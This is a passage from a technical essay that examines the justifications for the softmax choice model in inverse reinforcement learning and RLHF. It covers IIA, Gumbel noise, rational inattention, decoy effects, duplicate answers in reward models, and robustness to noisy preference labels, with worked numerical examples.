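The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are the exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. In the walker's case, if a gap of 0.2 gives odds of 2.72 to 1, a gap of 0.4 must give 2.72², or 7.4 to 1, and a gap of 1 must give 2.72⁵, or about 148 to 1. If the odds depended on the ratio of two rewards instead of their difference, the same argument would make each weight a power of the reward, and IIA would still hold.

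The second premise is hard to test because reward learning has no separate measure of reward. A researcher who accepts IIA can always define the reward as the logarithm of v(c), which makes the exponential true by definition. The definition matters once the learner uses the reward in other calculations, for example by adding it up over the steps of a walk or averaging it over uncertain outcomes. This assumes that the log odds of choice are on the same scale as whatever people add up and average, which doesn't follow from IIA.

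### Pitis's theorem

Pitis extends Luce's result to sequences of decisions. The theorem applies the standard axioms of expected utility when the environment determines what happens, so the agent values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, but it applies IIA and monotonicity when the agent chooses. Monotonicity means that the agent is more likely to choose better options and that improving an option never makes the choice set worse.

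Pitis applies IIA twice. One part is the premise about odds and reward differences. The other is new, and by Pitis's own account it is a strong assumption that does much of the work. It requires the probability of an option to depend only on how much value the choice set would lose without it. Together the axioms force softmax over actions, and they also fix the value of having the choice:

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(c)).

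At β = 5, the walker's three routes are together worth 1.06 by this formula, although the best is worth 1 and her average reward is 0.94. The difference between 1.06 and 0.94 is the entropy of her choice divided by β. Pitis interprets it as the value of being able to choose, and admits that the axioms don't explain why choice should be valuable. A second, identical path through the park would raise the total to 1.17.

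The theorem is advice for designers, who may want an agent that values keeping its options open, but it would be odd to assume that people value this too. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) say it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

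### Two options are not enough

The theorem requires at least three options. With only two, there is no third option that could change the odds between them, and the functional equation has no odds to multiply together. Any increasing curve that depends on the reward difference then satisfies IIA, including the normal (probit) curve. Pitis accepts that softmax remains natural for pairwise comparisons in RLHF but that IIA alone does not imply it. The axiom therefore gives no reason to prefer the logistic curve in pairwise comparisons, where developers use it most.

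A defender could reply that annotators would obey IIA if shown three answers, so the odds from separate pairs should multiply. Testing this takes a lot of data. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 73.1% of the time and b to c 73.1% of the time. The logistic curve predicts that they prefer a to c 88.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. A researcher would need thousands of comparisons of the same three answers to tell the two curves apart. The curves differ more for larger gaps, which affects how large a reward difference the learner infers.

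### Gumbel noise

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed a derivation in which the person always picks the option that seems best at that moment. She values each option c at r(c) + ε(c), where ε(c) is a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail to the right. The probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ sets the spread.

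To find the probability that c wins, take the density of c's total at x, multiply it by the probability that every other total is below x, and integrate over x. The Gumbel formula makes this easy because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Writing S for Σ exp(r(c′)/σ) and substituting t = exp(−x/σ), one gets

P(c) = ∫₀^∞ exp(r(c)/σ) exp(−tS) dt = exp(r(c)/σ) / S.

This is the softmax choice model with β = 1/σ.

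The softmax derivation assumes Gumbel noise, but the sum of many small disturbances tends towards a normal distribution, which gives the probit curve for two options. Gumbel distributions arise as the limit for the largest of many draws. Pitis suggests that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates might produce roughly Gumbel errors, but leaves the argument unfinished. Although the derivation looks like a theory of how people choose, Rawat and Rust defend the Gumbel assumption on computational grounds. They call it restrictive but say that it greatly reduces computation, since normal noise yields no closed formula. They say the same of the assumption that the disturbances are independent over time.

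According to Pitis, the psychologist John Yellott proved in 1977 that with three or more options and independent noise from one common distribution, IIA holds if and only if the noise is Gumbel. Assuming Gumbel noise in these models is therefore equivalent to assuming IIA, so it gives IIA no independent support.

The derivation also doesn't specify what the noise is. In the economists' version, Rawat and Rust explain, the noise is a part of the person's reward that she can see and the researcher can't, such as her mood this evening, so she makes no mistakes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, treat it as variation between people, so the learned reward describes a population with differing tastes. Reward learning usually treats it as error. All three interpretations give the same probabilities, but the right way to help someone depends on which one is correct. A robot guide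 should let a walker take the main road if she feels like it tonight, but point her to the park if she is taking the main road by mistake.

### The cost of deliberation

A third approach keeps the reward fixed and adds a cost for deliberation. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a shift from a prior distribution p₀, which describes how the person would choose without thinking, to a new distribution p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that reaching a less probable outcome costs more. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so the cost function has to turn products into sums, the reverse of Luce's functional equation, and must therefore be −(1/β) log p.

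The person then maximises her expected reward minus the cost of moving away from her prior:

Σ p(c) r(c) − (1/β) Σ p(c) log(p(c)/p₀(c)).

In the solution, p(c) is proportional to p₀(c) exp(β r(c)). When β is zero, she follows her prior, and as β grows, she approaches the best option. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite this result as a theoretical justification for softmax in IRL and note that the justification requires the person to start out indifferent between her actions.

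People with habits favor some options before they consider the rewards. Suppose the walker's prior is 20% park, 70% main road and 10% ring road, and her rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 as before. At β = 5 she takes the park on 43.6% of evenings and the main road on 56.2%. A learner that assumes a uniform prior will infer that the main road's reward is about 0.05 higher than the park's, because it attributes the effect of her habit to her rewards.

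Ortega and Braun motivate their axioms with the physical work needed to push a gas molecule into one part of a box. They allow the exchange rate between information and energy to differ between devices, and the physics does not determine the rate for a person thinking about routes. Their cost also ignores how difficult the options are to compare, so choosing between two long proofs has the same cost as choosing between two ice creams if the prior and final probabilities are the same.

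Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, published in 2015, describe deliberation in more detail. Their chooser doesn't know how good the options are. She can investigate before choosing, and she decides what to find out and how thoroughly. If the cost of investigating is proportional to the information gained, as measured by Shannon's entropy, her best strategy gives

P(c) proportional to w(c) exp(r(c)/λ),

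where λ is the price of information. The weight w(c) is the probability with which she picks c on average, over all the situations she thinks possible, and it depends on her prior beliefs. In their 2011 draft, Matějka and McKay show that plain softmax follows if the options look equivalent to her beforehand. When they don't, the weights remain in the formula, and some can be zero. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), a recent econometrics paper, notes this possibility too. If the walker is sure enough that the ring road is never worth taking, she won't spend any effort checking it and will never take it.

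The rational inattention derivation is probably the most attractive as psychology, because it explains the noise by something people plainly do. But it supports a softmax with weights, and reward learning normally leaves the weights out. The exponential form also depends on using Shannon's measure of information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given prior, the same theory with other measures of information cost can produce the choice probabilities of any model with additive noise. Demonstrations raise a further problem because, as Rawat and Rust point out, Matějka and McKay's model covers a single decision. Someone who learns about her options over a sequence of choices carries her beliefs from one choice to the next, so a model of her would have to track those beliefs.

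### Randomising on purpose

In 2015, Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki proposed a more general theory called additive perturbed utility. A person chooses the probability of picking each option so as to maximise her average reward minus a cost c(p) for each probability p. The total cost rises as she concentrates probability on one option. If c(p) = (1/β) p log p, she chooses by softmax.

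Other costs give other models. Suppose each route taken with probability p adds p²/2 to the cost. If the park has a reward of 1 and the main road 0.8, she takes the park 60% of the time and the main road 40%. When a river path with a reward of 0.7 opens, her best probabilities become 50% for the park, 30% for the main road and 20% for the river path. The odds of park against main road rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.67 to 1, violating IIA. The exponential in this derivation also comes from IIA, since Fudenberg and colleagues prove, according to Pitis, that the entropy cost is the only additive cost whose choices satisfy it.

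### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used recordings of classical music, but the version with buses is better known. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. Under IIA, the odds between car and red bus must stay even, and since the two buses are equally good, each of the three options gets a probability of one third. The commuter's probability of driving therefore falls from one half to one third. It is much more plausible that she still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses.

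The noise derivation goes wrong here by treating the disturbances as independent. Whatever makes the red bus appealing on a given morning, such as rain or a shortage of parking, makes the blue bus appealing too. Matějka and McKay's chooser avoids the problem because she knows that the buses are duplicates and treats them as one option, which she can do because the weights w(c) change when the blue bus is added. In Ortega and Braun's model, the problem returns if the prior gives the new bus as large a share as each of the others. Softmax satisfies IIA, contrary to what Cundy and Filan write, and Debreu's objection is that people's choices do not.

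Pitis gives an example in which a language model has eleven equally good candidate replies. Ten are paraphrases of each other and one says something different. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the distinct reply 9%. This split reflects only the number of paraphrases. Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences over text must violate IIA because almost any message has near-equivalents.

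### Experiments on choice sets

Psychologists have since found the similarity effect from Debreu's thought experiment in the laboratory. In 1971 David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked 234 students which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. They used all 36 pairs of nine celebrities: three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. Luce's model, which for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, did not fit. A model in which shared features cancel out fitted better. This matters for RLHF because the students saw only pairs. A single comparison can't violate IIA, but a set of comparisons can still show that no single scale of weights fits the choices.

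In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published studies of how adding a third option affects choice. They offered one group of 106 people two options and another group of 115 the same two plus a third. In one study, the original options were $6 and an elegant pen, and the added option was a less attractive pen. In the other, the original options were a $170 camera and a $240 camera, and the added option was a $470 model. The table compares their results with what IIA predicts, taking the third option's observed share as given.

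| Option | Share of two | IIA prediction for three | Observed share of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 in cash | 64% | 63% | 52% |
| Elegant pen | 36% | 35% | 46% |
| Less attractive pen (added) | – | 2% | 2% |
| $170 camera | 50% | 39.5% | 22% |
| $240 camera | 50% | 39.5% | 57% |
| $470 camera (added) | – | 21% | 21% |

Almost nobody wanted the worse pen, but it acted as a decoy that made the good pen look better. The expensive camera made the middle one a compromise. In both cases an option gained share when a competitor appeared, which no correlation in the noise can explain. If a person picks the option with the highest total, adding another option can only take choices away from the others. These effects therefore count against every model of this kind, including probit.

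It is less clear how far the result extends. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the decoy effect largely disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly, instead of reading lists of numerical attributes. An annotator who compares four written answers is in neither situation, so the pen and camera studies are weak evidence of how she chooses.

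People's choices may also be intransitive. In 1969 Tversky showed students pairs drawn from five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Most of the eight students he tested in full tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked almost the same, but the better chance between the first and last. Softmax cannot reproduce this cycle, because it implies that someone who usually chooses the larger prize in every neighbouring pair will choose it even more often between the first and last gambles. But Tversky had picked the eight from a group of eighteen because they showed signs of such cycles, so the study is weak evidence of how common the cycles are. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that most data of this kind also fit people whose preferences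 are transitive at any moment but change over time. The cycles are therefore weaker evidence against the model than the effects of similarity.

### Duplicates in reward models

Xu and colleagues show that assuming IIA can make a reward learner rank the minority's preferred answer highest. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer, 40% want a long one, and nobody cares which short answer they get. If each person compares one short answer with one long answer, the short one wins 60% of the time and the learner correctly gives it the higher reward. If everyone instead chooses among two short answers and one long one, the short answers split the majority's votes and get 30% each, while the long one gets 40%. A softmax learner then assigns the long answer a higher reward than either short one, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

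They also trained a reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Another GPT-4, prompted to act as an annotator, picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers it saw. Trained on 800 queries with two answers each, the reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each of the 800 queries instead had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The researchers report results only for this prompt, but say that others behave similarly. Since no people took part, the experiment is evidence about what the learner does when choices violate IIA, not about how often human annotators violate it.

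Standard RLHF mostly avoids this failure because it uses pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might convert choices from larger sets into pairs, but warn that this could also have flaws. In their own example, the conversion fails if each choice counts as a win over both rejected answers, because the long answer then beats each short one by 40 to 30 and the error is just as large as before. The conversion works if people rank all three answers, since 60% of them then place each short answer above the long one.

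Using pairwise comparisons doesn't protect every method either. Some algorithms use the probability that a language model gives a text as the text's reward. If people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, a model fitted to those preferences should give the short answer 1.5 times the probability of the long one. But this ratio applies to each wording, so if the short answer's idea has 10 wordings and the long answer's has 100, the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since a long message usually has more equivalent wordings.

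### IIA within groups

The usual repair for duplicates is to apply IIA only among similar options. McFadden's nested logit model, published in 1978, sorts the options into groups, or nests. Within nest k the person chooses by softmax with parameter β_k. She chooses between nests by softmax too, with a lower parameter μ, and scores each nest by

(1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k r(c)), with the sum running over the options in the nest.

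If the ten paraphrases among Pitis's eleven replies are in one nest, the odds of choosing a paraphrase over the distinct reply are 10 raised to the power μ/β_k. When the two parameters are equal, the model is ordinary softmax, the odds are 10 to 1, and the distinct reply gets 9% of choices. When μ is a fifth of β_k, the odds fall to 1.58 to 1 and the distinct reply gets 39%. Its share approaches a half as μ/β_k approaches zero.

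The model also predicts that, for the same gap in reward, people choose more decisively between similar options than between dissimilar ones, because two options from the same nest are compared at β_k and two from different nests at μ. This agrees with the idea that common features cancel, which fitted the celebrity choices. In RLHF, using one β for all pairs would then exaggerate the reward gaps between similar answers relative to those between dissimilar ones.

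Nested logit requires someone to define the groups. That is easy for buses but hard for text, because two answers can agree in content but differ in tone, and similarity is a matter of degree. Pitis knew of no work that had developed RLHF with nested logit, and called it an open direction. Some models of robot demonstrations discount near-duplicate movements without using fixed groups. When μ is no larger than β_k, nested logit is still a model in which each person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is highest, so it cannot reproduce the decoy and compromise effects.

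### Do the derivations support each other?

Pitis lists these derivations alongside several others and takes their agreement as evidence that the softmax form is structurally important. Their agreement would also be strong evidence about people if the derivations had independent premises, just as a biologist can be more confident in a fossil's age when two unrelated dating methods agree.

Most of the premises here are related through IIA. Luce assumes it directly. Gumbel noise is equivalent to IIA among models with independent, identically distributed noise, and IIA selects the entropy cost among additive costs. Pitis acknowledges that all three share IIA. They amount to one claim about people, and the commuter with the blue bus is a counterexample to all of them. Finding another set of axioms equivalent to IIA would not make IIA any more likely to be true.

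The information-cost derivations add some support for softmax because they start from the effort of deciding and don't explicitly assume IIA. But the exponential again comes from a rule that turns products into sums, or from Shannon's measure of information, and the resulting formula includes prior weights. If the ratios between those weights stay the same whatever other options are available, IIA follows and the model again mishandles duplicate options. If the weights adjust to the choice set, the theory handles duplicates correctly but no longer supports the plain softmax model.

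Because the derivations agree, a researcher can use softmax where IIA is roughly true without knowing whether the randomness comes from shifting moods or from the effort of thinking. IIA is most plausible when the options are few and clearly different, and the person has no strong habits or expectations about them. A choice among three very different routes home may meet these conditions, but a choice among all possible drives across a city or all possible replies to a prompt does not, because those sets contain countless near-duplicates.

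## Full support and the problem of zero-likelihood demonstrations

A simpler argument for the softmax choice model does not rely on IIA or maximum entropy. People sometimes choose an option they like less, and a learner that assumes they never do cannot interpret those choices correctly. Softmax avoids this problem because it has full support, meaning that it gives every option a probability above zero as long as β and the rewards are finite. This inferential argument is a good reason to allow for errors, but it does not favor softmax over other models that allow for them.

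### One slip under perfect choice

Suppose the walker chooses each evening between the park and the main road, and a learner considers three possible rewards. Under the first she prefers the park by 0.2, under the second she prefers the main road by 0.2, and under the third she doesn't care. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward R after n choices:

P(R | c₁, …, cₙ) = P(R) · P(c₁ | R) · … · P(cₙ | R) / P(c₁, …, cₙ).

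The learner starts 98% confident in the first reward and 1% confident in each of the others. The walker then takes the park on nine evenings and the main road on one. If the learner assumes that she always takes the better route, the first reward gives her evening on the main road a probability of zero, so the probability of the whole sequence is also zero. The second reward rules out the sequence too, because it gives each evening in the park a probability of zero. Under the third reward she is indifferent and picks at random, which produces this sequence with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Since this is the only probability above zero, the learner becomes certain that she doesn't care which way she goes.

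No prior can prevent this. A learner that began 99.9999% confident in the first reward would still end at zero, and one that began certain would have to divide zero by zero. A thousand more evenings in the park wouldn't help, because their likelihoods would only multiply the zero. The size of the slip doesn't matter either, since the model gives a route that is worse by 0.001 the same zero probability as one that is worse by 1,000.

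Under softmax with β = 5, the first reward gives the ten evenings a probability of 0.731⁹ × 0.269, or 0.016. That is about 16 times the probability under indifference and 3,000 times the probability under the second reward, so the learner becomes more confident in the first reward despite the slip.

### Constraints and margins

The earliest IRL methods didn't use probabilities, but they had the same problem. Parr's lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), explain the method that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. It requires each demonstrated action to be worth at least as much as every alternative, counting later rewards. These requirements are linear inequalities in the reward, so they are easy to solve, but a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that puts the demonstrated actions furthest ahead of the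 alternatives, with a cap on the size of the rewards.

Such inequalities can be applied to the walker, with minutes of greenery as the only feature and w as its weight. An evening in the park requires 10w ≥ 5w, so w can't be negative. An evening on the main road requires 5w ≥ 10w, so w can't be positive. If the walker does each once, w must be zero. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that human demonstrators may well violate the assumption of optimality because their rationality is bounded. According to Parr, Ng and Russell's version for continuous states replaces the strict inequalities with a soft penalty, in case no reward can satisfy them.

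*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) introduced the margin method used in the taxi study. The method requires a larger margin over paths that differ more from the demonstrated one, so a weight of zero no longer qualifies. If the margin is 1, the evening in the park requires w to be at least 0.2 and the evening on the main road requires it to be at most −0.2, so no weight satisfies both. Ratliff and colleagues solve this with slack variables, which let a demonstration miss its margin but add a penalty when it does. If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall and the walker slips once in ten evenings, the slip does almost no harm, because the method gives a weight of 0.2 unless it also penalises large weights very heavily.

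Their guarantees are weaker in this case, however, because their main bound on the learner's errors over a long series of demonstrations assumes that some weights satisfy every margin. Ziebart and colleagues say that often no such weights exist, sometimes because the model leaves out something people care about rather than because people err. They also object that the method can't give the probability of a path. Even with imperfect demonstrations, though, the method beat the fastest-route baseline in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study.

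### Other ways to allow for error

With slack variables, a learner can already tolerate errors without softmax. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) avoids assuming an infallible expert by assuming instead that the expert is more likely to choose an action the more valuable it is. It models this with the exponential of Q*, because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Any increasing function would satisfy the same assumption, so the reason for choosing the exponential is convenience.

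Their experiments support the first step. They generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect experts. One had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other looked ahead only a limited number of steps. Neither chose by softmax, yet the Bayesian method produced better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm and recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones. This is some evidence that softmax can work even when it is false. But the researchers didn't try another noise model, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the exponential was responsible for the better results.

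There are several obvious alternatives. In a constant-error model, the person picks the worse option with a fixed probability, whatever the gap. The probit curve also has full support, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. A third possibility is to mix softmax with random answers, and one of the papers that established RLHF did exactly that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. They describe their model as Bradley–Terry, but they add a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With β set to 1, the probability of preferring a to b is

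P(a over b) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers happen to be right, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5%, however obvious the comparison. They say they need this assumption because people have a constant chance of making an error, which doesn't vanish as the difference in reward becomes extreme.

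*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, uses similar simulated teachers. Each teacher chooses by softmax, and then its answer is flipped with a constant probability. Flipping 5% of softmax answers gives exactly the formula above.

### Nine ordinary choices and one blunder

The difference between these models matters most when someone makes a large mistake. Suppose an annotator whose true reward is R1 compares ten pairs of answers. In nine pairs, β times the gap in reward is 1, and she picks the better answer. In the tenth, β times the gap is 20, but she picks the worse answer, perhaps because she misread the labels. Another candidate reward, R2, reverses every gap, so under R2 she made nine small mistakes and got the comparison with the largest gap right.

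Under softmax, the odds of a right choice against a wrong one are exp(β × gap). Each ordinary choice multiplies the odds of R1 against R2 by e, and the blunder divides them by e²⁰. Together, the choices multiply the odds by e⁻¹¹, so the evidence favours R2 by about 60,000 to 1.

If 10% of answers are random, an ordinary choice has a probability of 70.8% under R1 and 29.2% under R2, a ratio of 2.42. Nine such choices multiply the odds in favour of R1 by about 2,900. The blunder has a probability of 5% under R1 and 95% under R2, so it divides those odds by only 19. The same ten answers now favour R1 by about 150 to 1.

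| Model | Error rate when β × gap = 1 | Error rate when β × gap = 20 | Verdict on the ten choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect choice | 0 | 0 | Rules out both rewards |
| Probit, scaled to match softmax at 1 | 26.9% | about 10⁻³⁴ | R2 by more than 10³⁰ to 1 |
| Softmax | 26.9% | 2 in a billion | R2 by 60,000 to 1 |
| Softmax with 10% random answers | 29.2% | 5% | R1 by 150 to 1 |
| Constant error | 26.9% | 26.9% | R1 by 3,000 to 1 |

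Every model except perfect choice has full support, but they assign the blunder very different probabilities. A probability of two in a billion is positive, so the blunder doesn't eliminate R1, but a learner would need more than 20 ordinary choices to outweigh it. Full support keeps a single observation from permanently ruling out a reward function, but doesn't limit how much that observation counts.

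How much one blunder can count against a reward function depends on the tail of the noise model, meaning how fast the error rate falls as the reward gap grows. The penalty for a blunder, measured as minus the log of its probability, grows roughly in proportion to the gap under softmax and to the square of the gap under probit. If 10% of answers are random, the penalty can't exceed 3.0, so four ordinary choices outweigh a blunder of any size. If only one answer in 4,000 is random, the evidence is about even, and if one in 1,000 is, it favours R1 by 4 to 1. The softmax learner's confidence in R2 therefore depends on being nearly certain that annotators almost never click the wrong button.

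Real learners consider more than two rewards, which makes the result less extreme but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the learner fits a single weight that multiplies every gap, so that a weight of 1 gives R1 and −1 gives R2. The best fit under softmax is about −0.06, which is small but has the wrong sign. Maximum margin planning does no better, because its penalty also grows in proportion to the gap. With a margin of 1, a penalty proportional to the shortfall and little pressure towards small weights, it gives −0.05. A neural network is more flexible and may fit the blunder by getting only that pair and similar ones wrong.

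A heavier tail isn't always safer, though. Suppose a robot has learned a reward that strongly favours carrying on with its task, and a person presses the emergency stop. Under a softmax model, the press makes the learned reward improbable. A learner that assumes 10% random answers may well treat the press as a mistake, because no single choice can shift its odds by more than a factor of 19. This limit keeps one misclick from overturning a correct reward, but it also makes a wrong reward harder to correct. Which model is better depends on how often people make mistakes when one option is much better than the other.

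### Methods for wrong labels in RLHF

In RLHF the usual form of this problem is a wrong label, where the data record the worse answer as the preferred one. One approach assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version for direct preference optimisation called Robust DPO. If L(a, b) is the ordinary loss when the label says that a beat b, the corrected loss is

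[(1 − ε) L(a, b) − ε L(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε).

The average of this loss over random flips equals the loss on the correct labels, so the flips cancel out with enough data. According to the guide, values of ε between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation.

The correction removes the average bias in a large dataset, but it doesn't protect against a single blunder. In the ten-choice example, the ordinary softmax loss is lower for R2 by 11, and the corrected loss, with ε at 5%, is lower for R2 by 12.2. Random flips make preferences look weaker than they are, so the correction strengthens the effect of every label, including the wrong one.

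Other methods do limit it. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the reward to the share of comparisons with the highest likelihood and ignores the rest. If it can drop one comparison in ten, it drops the blunder when evaluating R1 and one of the ordinary choices when evaluating R2, and the evidence then favours R1 by about 2,200 to 1. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) instead learns a separate adjustment for each comparison, so it can treat some as outliers. This method, R³M, generally did better than the standard loss in simulated control tasks with three kinds of noise. The exception was a task in which only 6.25% of the data were corrupt, and the ranges of the results overlapped somewhat.

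Simulated noise is a weak test of whether a method suits real people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed proportion of pairs chosen at random. This makes errors as likely in obvious comparisons as in close ones. A method that does well on this test can handle labels flipped at a constant rate, but the result carries over to real people only if their errors follow the same pattern.

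Recent work has moved away from a single error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the noise depends on the instance. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each answer. Its labels mark single answers as good or bad instead of comparing them. Pan, Yang and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest, using another reward model to set each label's chance of flipping. Their method chooses error rates that make the repaired labels resemble the clean ones, then trains the reward model with a correction like that of Robust DPO. The table gives R² on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

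| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate error rates (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The better reward model also led to safer behaviour. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 when trained with the uncorrected PKU-SafeRLHF reward model and 0.794 when trained with the one corrected by CleanRM. The best competing method reached 0.749.

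These are large improvements, but Pan and colleagues built the noise to vary between answers, so a method with a single error rate was bound to do poorly. The size of the gap in the table is therefore weak evidence about real annotators. The need for clean labels is more instructive, since error rates for individual answers generally can't be recovered from noisy feedback alone, as Pan and colleagues note. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here, because a surprising label may reflect either an unusual preference or a mistake.

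Real datasets seem to differ greatly in how noisy they are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on several preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. These can't be literal error rates, because SHP's labels would then be barely better than chance. A flag may also mean that reasonable people disagree or that the model is poor. Still, the range makes it hard to defend a single noise rate, such as 10%, for all feedback.

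### Do errors shrink as the stakes grow?

None of these results shows how often people err when the reward gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues assert that the error rate has a floor, but they don't measure it. They say their modifications to the basic method helped in early experiments, but their published tests, which remove parts of the method one at a time, never remove the 10% assumption. Those tests also used labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher reward, so they couldn't have shown whether the assumption helps with human error.

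Their comparison of human and synthetic labels is a little more informative. On most Atari games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest human error, disagreement between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace of work as causes. But the comparison measures the overall loss in performance from using human labels, and doesn't separate mistakes on obvious pairs from mistakes on close ones.

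It is reasonable to expect errors to become rarer as the gap grows, because a large difference is usually easier to see. Pan and colleagues expect annotators to agree when a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one reply does so while the other says 2 PM. They expect more disagreement when one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. This is plausible, but it is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it doesn't imply that errors on the first kind of pair ever become as rare as about two in a billion.

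People also take more care when a mistake would be worse for them, as the rational inattention model predicts. This applies to a driver choosing whether to overtake, but much less to an annotator, because someone else bears the consequences if she approves a dangerous answer by mistake. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so they almost certainly pressed the wrong key sometimes. For such labels, a floor on the error rate seems considerably more likely than the softmax tail.

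Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by mixing in comparisons whose answer is beyond dispute, such as a correct reply against gibberish, and counting the mistakes. If 10% of answers are random, a hundred such comparisons should produce about five errors, whereas softmax predicts essentially none. Measuring the exact rate of random answers would take more work. To be reasonably sure that it is below one in 4,000, the rate at which the verdict on the ten choices changes, researchers would need over 20,000 of these comparisons without a mistake.

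## Inferring the strength of a preference from how often people err

The softmax model assumes that people err less often as the gap in reward between options grows, so the frequency of a person's errors indicates how strongly she prefers the better option. If she never erred, her choices would reveal only which option she prefers. Authors mention this benefit less often than full support (every option having a nonzero probability), and it depends far more on how people really err.

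### From frequencies to gaps

Suppose the walker takes the park every evening. She evidently prefers it to the main road, but she would behave in the same way whether the gap in reward was 0.001 or 1,000. Under softmax, dividing the probability of one option by that of another cancels the partition function and leaves

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (r(a) − r(b))), so r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) log(P(a) / P(b)).

The reward gap between two options is the log odds of choosing the better one, divided by β. At β = 5, a walker who walks through the park on 73.1% of evenings has odds of 2.72 to 1, so the gap is 0.2. If she does so on 95% of evenings, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is 0.59. A researcher who doesn't know β still learns the ratio of the two gaps, which is about three to one.

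Noisy choices can therefore be more informative than perfect ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for people who compare pieces of behaviour. Softmax answers determine the reward of every possible step if β is known, the data are unlimited and the comparisons cover every possible piece of behaviour, including single steps and doing nothing. Perfect answers to the same questions never determine the scale of the rewards. In some environments, they would also stay the same under any change to the rewards that keeps the steps in the same order and keeps zero at zero.

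Large gaps are hard to measure from limited data because errors become rare. In 100 comparisons of the same two options, with β set to 1, three errors imply a gap of 3.5, two imply 3.9 and one implies 4.6. With no errors, the best-fitting gap is infinite. A single accidental error can therefore change the estimate for a strong preference considerably, but it barely changes the estimate for a weak preference, where a quarter of the answers are errors.

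### Demonstrations in one environment

When someone demonstrates a sequence of actions, the log odds give the gap between the actions' total values, including everything that follows from them. They do not separate the reward of an action from the reward of where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much this leaves open for a demonstrator who follows causal entropy maximisation. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, the rewards that produce her behaviour are

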